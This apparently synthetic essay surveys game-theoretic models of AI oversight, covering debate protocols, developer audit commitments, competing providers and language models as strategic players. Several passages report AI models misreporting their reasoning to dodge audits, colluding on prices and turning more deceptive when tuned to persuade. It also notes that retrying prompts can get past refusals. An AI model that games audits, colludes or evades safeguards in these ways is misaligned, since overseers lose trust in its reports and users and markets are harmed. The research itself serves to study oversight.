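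The second debater can use this method against any prover without knowing where the mistakes are. Honesty is therefore a dominant strategy, the best choice whatever the other side does. This guarantee holds for each question rather than on average. Li and colleagues argue that training for dominant strategies is much more stable than training for a Stackelberg equilibrium, but they don't test this with trained models.

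They also prove that no protocol can do much better if it can only ask for human judgements and can't see how people reach them, because it needs a number of judgements at least proportional to $\rho^d$. Long mathematical proofs, where a single mistake can ruin the conclusion, are therefore a poor fit for this kind of debate. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest leaving such proofs to a proof checker like Lean and debating only claims that rest on uncertain evidence.

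*Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) questions how all these protocols measure difficulty. Even a very capable AI is unlikely to solve the worst cases of NP-hard problems, so the paper argues that the theory should focus on what AI systems can learn.

There is little evidence from practice so far. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found no documented case of a leading AI lab using such oversight protocols in production. However, related methods have been used in large-scale training. Li and colleagues point to DeepSeekMath-V2, a mathematics model trained using one model to criticise proofs and another to criticise those criticisms.

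## Developers, deployed models and users as leaders and followers

In a prover-verifier game or a debate, whoever designs the protocol decides which side commits first. No one sets that order for developers, their AI models and the people who use them, so who leads depends on who can bind themselves, what the other side can see, and how quickly each side can change its behaviour.

### Who can commit to what

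A developer is a leader if it sets its rewards and audit rules before training a model and doesn't change them during training. The model doesn't have to read or believe the rules, because training responds to the rewards given and the audits carried out. In machine learning terms, Garrido-Merchán describes a credible commitment as frozen weights or a reward model that nobody can change.

Published rules for users are a weaker commitment because users usually can't see how strictly the developer enforces them, and the developer can change its enforcement without telling anyone.

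A deployed model with fixed weights is the leader, and its users are the followers who adapt to it. In *Emergent Alignment via Competition*, Collina, Goel and colleagues (2026) justify this order by noting that developers train models at great expense before release, and the weights then stay the same while users learn how to use them. A developer that runs the model on its own servers, instead of releasing the weights, can replace it at any time, so its commitment lasts only until the next update.

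Users can estimate a deployed model's probabilities by sending it the same prompt many times, but someone who receives a single message sees only one draw from them. *LLM-Stackelberg Games* (2025) models this second case, with the leader's model drawing the message and the follower seeing nothing else, and applies it to targeted phishing emails. *Sequential Equilibria in a Class of Infinite Extensive Form Games* (2026) extends the earlier result that slight noise need not destroy a leader's advantage to the duopoly, proving it for every sequential equilibrium.

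Mixing protects a deployed model less than it protects a building, because a user can try again after a refusal more easily than an attacker can after guards catch him at a gate. If a model refuses a dangerous request 99% of the time, a user who makes 100 independent attempts has a 63% chance of getting at least one answer.

### Retraining can reverse the order

Many developers keep updating their models after seeing what users do. *Who Leads and Who Follows in Strategic Classification?* (Zrnic, Mazumdar and colleagues, 2021) shows that in this case the side that updates more slowly is the leader. If a spam filter stays in place for months, spammers do best to write emails that get past it. If the filter retrains every few hours and spammers adapt once a week, they should write emails that will get through after the filter has adjusted. The paper also describes ride-sharing drivers who log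 off together to trigger higher fares and then come back to collect them.

In the inspection game, the leader can be a developer that audits how people use its model, and the follower can be a population of users who comply with a rule or violate it. Suppose the developer resets its audit rate every day to its best response to recent violations, while users change their habits slowly. If users keep the violation rate just under 1/4, the developer never audits, because auditing gives it a lower payoff than not auditing.

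| Who leads | Audit rate | Violation rate | Developer gets | Users get |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | 1/3 | 0 | −1/3 | 0 |
| Nobody | 1/3 | 1/4 | −1.25 | 0 |
| Users | 0 | Just under 1/4 | About −1.25 | About 0.25 |

When the developer reacts quickly, it loses everything it could have gained from commitment. The last row treats the users as a single player, as in the model of Zrnic and colleagues. One user among a million can't change the violation rate and has no reason to hold back, so users can lead only if they coordinate or if some of them are very large.

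Both sides can also benefit when the developer reacts quickly. Zrnic and colleagues study a developer that uses logistic regression, a standard method for predicting yes-or-no outcomes, to score people who can alter their own data at a cost. They prove that both the developer and the people prefer the equilibrium in which the people lead.

### What makes an audit rate believable

If every user complies, each audit costs the developer 1 and finds nothing, so the developer is tempted to announce a rate of 1/3 and then stop auditing. This saves it 1/3 per period until users notice. If play then falls back to the Nash equilibrium, the developer gets 11/12 less per period than if it had kept its word. Suppose the developer values each period at $\delta$ times the one before, and users take $T$ periods to notice. Stopping doesn't pay if

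$$\delta^T \ge \frac{4}{15}.$$

With $\delta = 0.99$, users have 131 periods to notice a change in the audit rate. If they can see which cases the developer audits, that is plenty of time to detect that audits have stopped completely. If the audit rate is 1/3, there is less than a 1% chance that twelve cases in a row go unaudited. A cut from 0.35 to 0.30 is enough to make violations profitable, but takes about 350 cases to detect. Users who never hear about audits that find nothing can't detect either change.

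The developer can therefore make its rate more believable by publishing every audit or by letting an outside organisation draw the cases. It should also announce a rate slightly above 1/3 to avoid the fragile tie that Bulinski and colleagues describe.

The draw must be random, and a language model is a poor choice for making it. Foster (2026), in *Do Language Models Mix?*, told six models to choose one action with a stated probability and another action otherwise. When the probabilities were unequal, models that could reason first almost always picked the likelier action. Such a model, told to audit a third of all cases, would audit almost none. When two of the models could see their earlier choices, they usually chose the one-in-three action exactly three times in ten decisions, so a follower who kept count could often predict the last few. Access to a random number generator cut the average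 error from 15–19 percentage points to 3 or less.

A rule for choosing which cases to audit can also create an incentive to misreport. *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies models that report how much each part of a prompt influenced their answer. A verifier checks some parts by changing them and seeing whether the answer changes. The model's penalty is the squared difference between its report and the measured influence.

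If a verifier allocates audits according to the importance that a model reports for each part, a model that reports zero for every part gets no audits and no penalty. Honest reports can be penalized because the verifier's measurements are noisy. For example, if replacing a part changes the answer half the time and the verifier tests it three times, an honest report of 0.5 incurs an average penalty of about 0.083 per audit. Zhang and colleagues computed the best reports for a perfectly rational agent and found that it lowered its reports to zero for 36.9% of the parts. The agent was always honest when the audits ignored its reports, and honest about 98% of the time when 10% of the audits were reserved for parts chosen without regard to them.

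That 10% isn't a general rule. If every part had an influence of 0.5, the paper's formulas imply that honesty would beat reporting all zeros only if the verifier reserved more than 25% of the audits. With ten tests per part, that threshold would be about 9%.

Zhang and colleagues also gave five commercial language models a menu of reports. When the menu listed each report's expected payoff, the models nearly always chose suppression under the flawed audit rule, which rewarded it, and honesty under the rule that didn't. They adapted much less when they had to work out the payoffs from a description of the rule.

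### Several misaligned providers and one user

A user who can choose between AI providers may do better than any single provider intends. In the model of Collina and colleagues, each provider commits to a conversation rule, which fixes what its AI will say at every point. The user sees all the rules, talks to the AIs and chooses an action. Every provider cares which action the user chooses, but none has quite the user's goals. The providers choose their rules at the same time, so they play a Nash equilibrium among themselves while jointly leading the user.

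The main condition is that some weighted average of the providers' payoffs comes close to the user's payoff. If $U_i(a,s)$ is provider $i$'s payoff when the user takes action $a$ in state $s$, and $u(a,s)$ is the user's, there must be non-negative weights $w_i$ that add up to 1, and a constant $c$, such that

$$\Big|\sum_i w_i U_i(a,s) + c - u(a,s)\Big| \le \varepsilon \quad \text{for every } a \text{ and } s.$$

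Suppose a doctor must choose drug A or drug B, and each is right for half of patients. The doctor gets 1 for choosing the right drug and 0 otherwise. Each drug's maker runs an AI adviser. The maker gets the doctor's payoff, plus 0.6 if the doctor prescribes its drug or minus 0.6 if the doctor prescribes the other one. The average of the two makers' payoffs equals the doctor's payoff, so $\varepsilon = 0$.

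If there were only one adviser, its maker would have it always recommend the maker's own drug, which gives the maker 1.1 on average, compared with 1 for honest advice. The doctor would then be right half the time. Now suppose both makers offer advisers and the doctor uses the more helpful one. If the doctor is right with probability $u$ below 1, the makers' payoffs total $2u$, because the bonuses cancel, so at least one maker gets less than 1. That maker could switch to honest advice, win the doctor and get 1. The doctor must therefore be right every time in any equilibrium.

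Competition doesn't help if the makers have the same bias. If both get the bonus for drug A, both prefer recommending A to everyone, and neither gains by offering honest advice.

The general proof adds up the providers' incentives in the same way, weighted by $w_i$. The approximation can be off by up to $\varepsilon$ on each side of the inequality, so the user's payoff in every equilibrium is at most $2\varepsilon$ below what a perfectly aligned provider would give. Collina and colleagues prove three versions of this result.

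- If the user consults every provider, the guarantee holds when a perfectly aligned provider could lead the user to the best action given everything that the user and the providers know.
- If the user reports their beliefs honestly and picks better actions with higher probability, rather than always the best one, an aligned provider only has to convey roughly how good each action is. The bound then has extra error terms. With two actions and a 1% chance that the conversation fails to converge, bringing just one of these terms down to 0.1 takes about 600 trillion rounds of conversation.
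- If the user evaluates the providers and then uses only the best one, as the doctor does, the guarantee needs no further assumptions about what anyone knows.

Collina and colleagues show that $\varepsilon$ becomes small if many providers try to match the user's payoffs and make independent random errors. With ten actions and ten states, their formula implies that about 2,000 providers are enough to bring $\varepsilon$ down to 0.05 with 99% confidence. Far fewer companies make leading models, and companies that train on similar data probably make similar errors.

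Their experiments test whether mixtures of models match people better than single models do. GPT-4.1 mini scored 1,000 moral scenarios using one prompt representing the user and 100 rewordings representing providers. The best non-negative combination of the 100 had about 52% less squared error than the best single one. For film ratings, where viewers' average ratings represented the user, the reduction was about 75%. A simple average did poorly, and for films it was worse than the best single model. In American opinion surveys, combinations of nine language models also matched individual respondents better than any one of the nine did.

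These results show that combining models helps, but the experiments measure average squared error, while the theorem concerns the largest error over all actions and states. Rewordings of a prompt are also a poor substitute for companies with their own commercial interests.

Collina and colleagues also computed equilibria of small games with up to six providers, in which the user picks one provider. The user's payoff never fell below the guarantee and in some games equalled it. The largest gains often came from adding a second provider.

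With many different users, the result depends on whether providers can treat them separately. In *Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition*, Collina, Goel and colleagues (2026) prove that if providers can commit to a different rule for each user, every user does nearly as well as with an aligned provider. This holds when each provider's payoff splits into one part per user and each user's payoff is close to a non-negative combination of the providers' parts for that user. If a provider must use one rule for everybody, as with open weights, the same condition allows equilibria in which the models reveal almost nothing useful, because a provider may withhold information from everyone when it dislikes what some users would do with it.

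All these theorems assume that users judge correctly how much each provider helps them. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, tuned language models to win over simulated audiences. A 6.3% rise in sales came with 14.0% more deceptive marketing, and a 7.5% rise in social media engagement came with 188.6% more disinformation. Competition for users who can't tell good advice from persuasive advice may therefore make models worse.

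### Language models as players

Foster also had the six models play a version of matching pennies in which the row player's prize for one of the two matches was two, four or eight times the base prize. In equilibrium, the row player plays each action half the time, whatever the size of this prize. But when it was eight times the base prize, the models played the action with the large prize 95% to 99.7% of the time, compared with 96% for people in an earlier experiment. In many of their written explanations, the models worked out the correct mixture and then argued for a single action. *Failure to Mix* (2025) found similar failures in earlier models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

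Given a random number generator, two of the models came close to equilibrium. The other four often didn't use it or used the wrong probabilities, and an opponent who knew their habits could earn about 4% to 14% more than the equilibrium payoff. Foster points out that many users may rely on the same model, so an opponent could learn its habits by playing against one user and then exploit the others.

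Models do better when the other side's behaviour is fixed or simple. Deshpande and Jacobson (2026), in *Strategic AI in Cournot Markets*, had GPT-4-era models choose output and investment over many periods in a simulated market. The models found nearly the best response to a firm that always produced its Nash output, in effect a committed opponent. They also did well against a firm that kept best responding to them. Against one another, they held output down and raised prices to as much as 200% of the Nash price. Requiring the few largest firms to play best responses brought prices back to the Nash level.

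*Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026) studied four firms that set prices for 200 periods, each run by a cheap language model with little or no reasoning. The Nash price for a single period was 1.33, and the price that maximised the firms' joint profit was 2.05. When all four firms used Claude, they captured 79% of the extra profit available from colluding, compared with 72% for Gemini and 24% for DeepSeek. Firms that used GPT captured none, because their prices drifted above 2.05 and never settled. Prices above 1.33 aren't necessarily mistakes, because the threat of a price war can sustain them in a repeated game.

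In mixed markets, Gemini opened with the highest price and the others priced a few cents below it. Once prices had settled, Gemini responded to a new undercut only about one time in five. It earned less than Claude or DeepSeek, although its prices kept profits high. A firm that sticks to a high price lets its rivals gain by undercutting it. If three firms hold their price at 2.05 and the fourth cuts to 1.50, the fourth firm's profit rises from 0.20 to 0.34 and each rival's falls to 0.08. In a duopoly where firms choose output, by contrast, the leader earns more than the follower because its commitment to a high output makes its rival produce less.

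Many firms already use learning algorithms to set prices. *How language model agents reshape price competition* (2026) tests language models against several such algorithms, including EXP3. These algorithms adjust only to their own results, while a language model can estimate how its rival will respond and set its price accordingly, much as a leader does against a learning follower.

Small details of an experiment can change its conclusions. Pechon-Elkins and Chun (2026), in *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs*, rechecked 1,855 interactions among seven models. A limit on response length caused some models to return empty answers, which the software silently replaced with fixed moves. The original analysis also incorrectly gave the equilibrium bluffing rate in one game as 0.34 instead of 2/3. After the corrections, the models' bluffing rates ranged from 0.11 to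 0.73, and a rate fitted to each model predicted its choices at least as well as any equilibrium did.

None of these experiments lets a model commit to a mixed strategy that its opponent can see. They provide evidence about how models respond to a fixed strategy and how badly they randomise, but they don't test whether a model would find the best mixed strategy to commit to.

### Does easy computation favour developers?

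The best commitment against one follower is easier to compute than a Nash equilibrium, but a developer meets none of the conditions that make it easy. It faces many types of user, doesn't know their payoffs and can't list every response its model might give. Even setting a price can be hard. *Pricing Online LLM Services with Data-Calibrated Stackelberg Routing Game* (2025) models a provider that sets its price before users divide their requests among services. The general form of this problem is NP-hard even when everything is linear, so the paper estimates users' preferences from data and solves a simplified version.

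Some of a developer's problems are much easier than this. A developer that only has to choose one audit rate can quickly compare the thresholds of a million types of user, and its main difficulty is getting evidence of what users gain from violations. The problem becomes computationally hard when the developer has to divide a limited number of audits among many kinds of request.

The leading firm in the duopoly earns more because it is bound to its output, and it would earn just as much if the right output had been hard to calculate. The follower usually has the easier calculation, because it only has to find a good reply to a strategy it can already see.

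NP-hardness limits AI systems as much as any other software, but it describes only the worst case. Los Angeles airport computes its patrols by solving an NP-hard problem, and many of the hardness proofs rely on artificial games or show only that very small errors are hard to achieve. A capable system might therefore routinely find commitments within a few per cent of optimal.

A developer can't rely on the computational hardness of finding an equilibrium for protection, because a user who wants to get around a model's safeguards needs only one prompt that works, not a solution to the whole game. Lee's models reached collusive prices without being told to compute an equilibrium. Hardness therefore limits what a developer can prove about its commitment more than it limits how good that commitment is.
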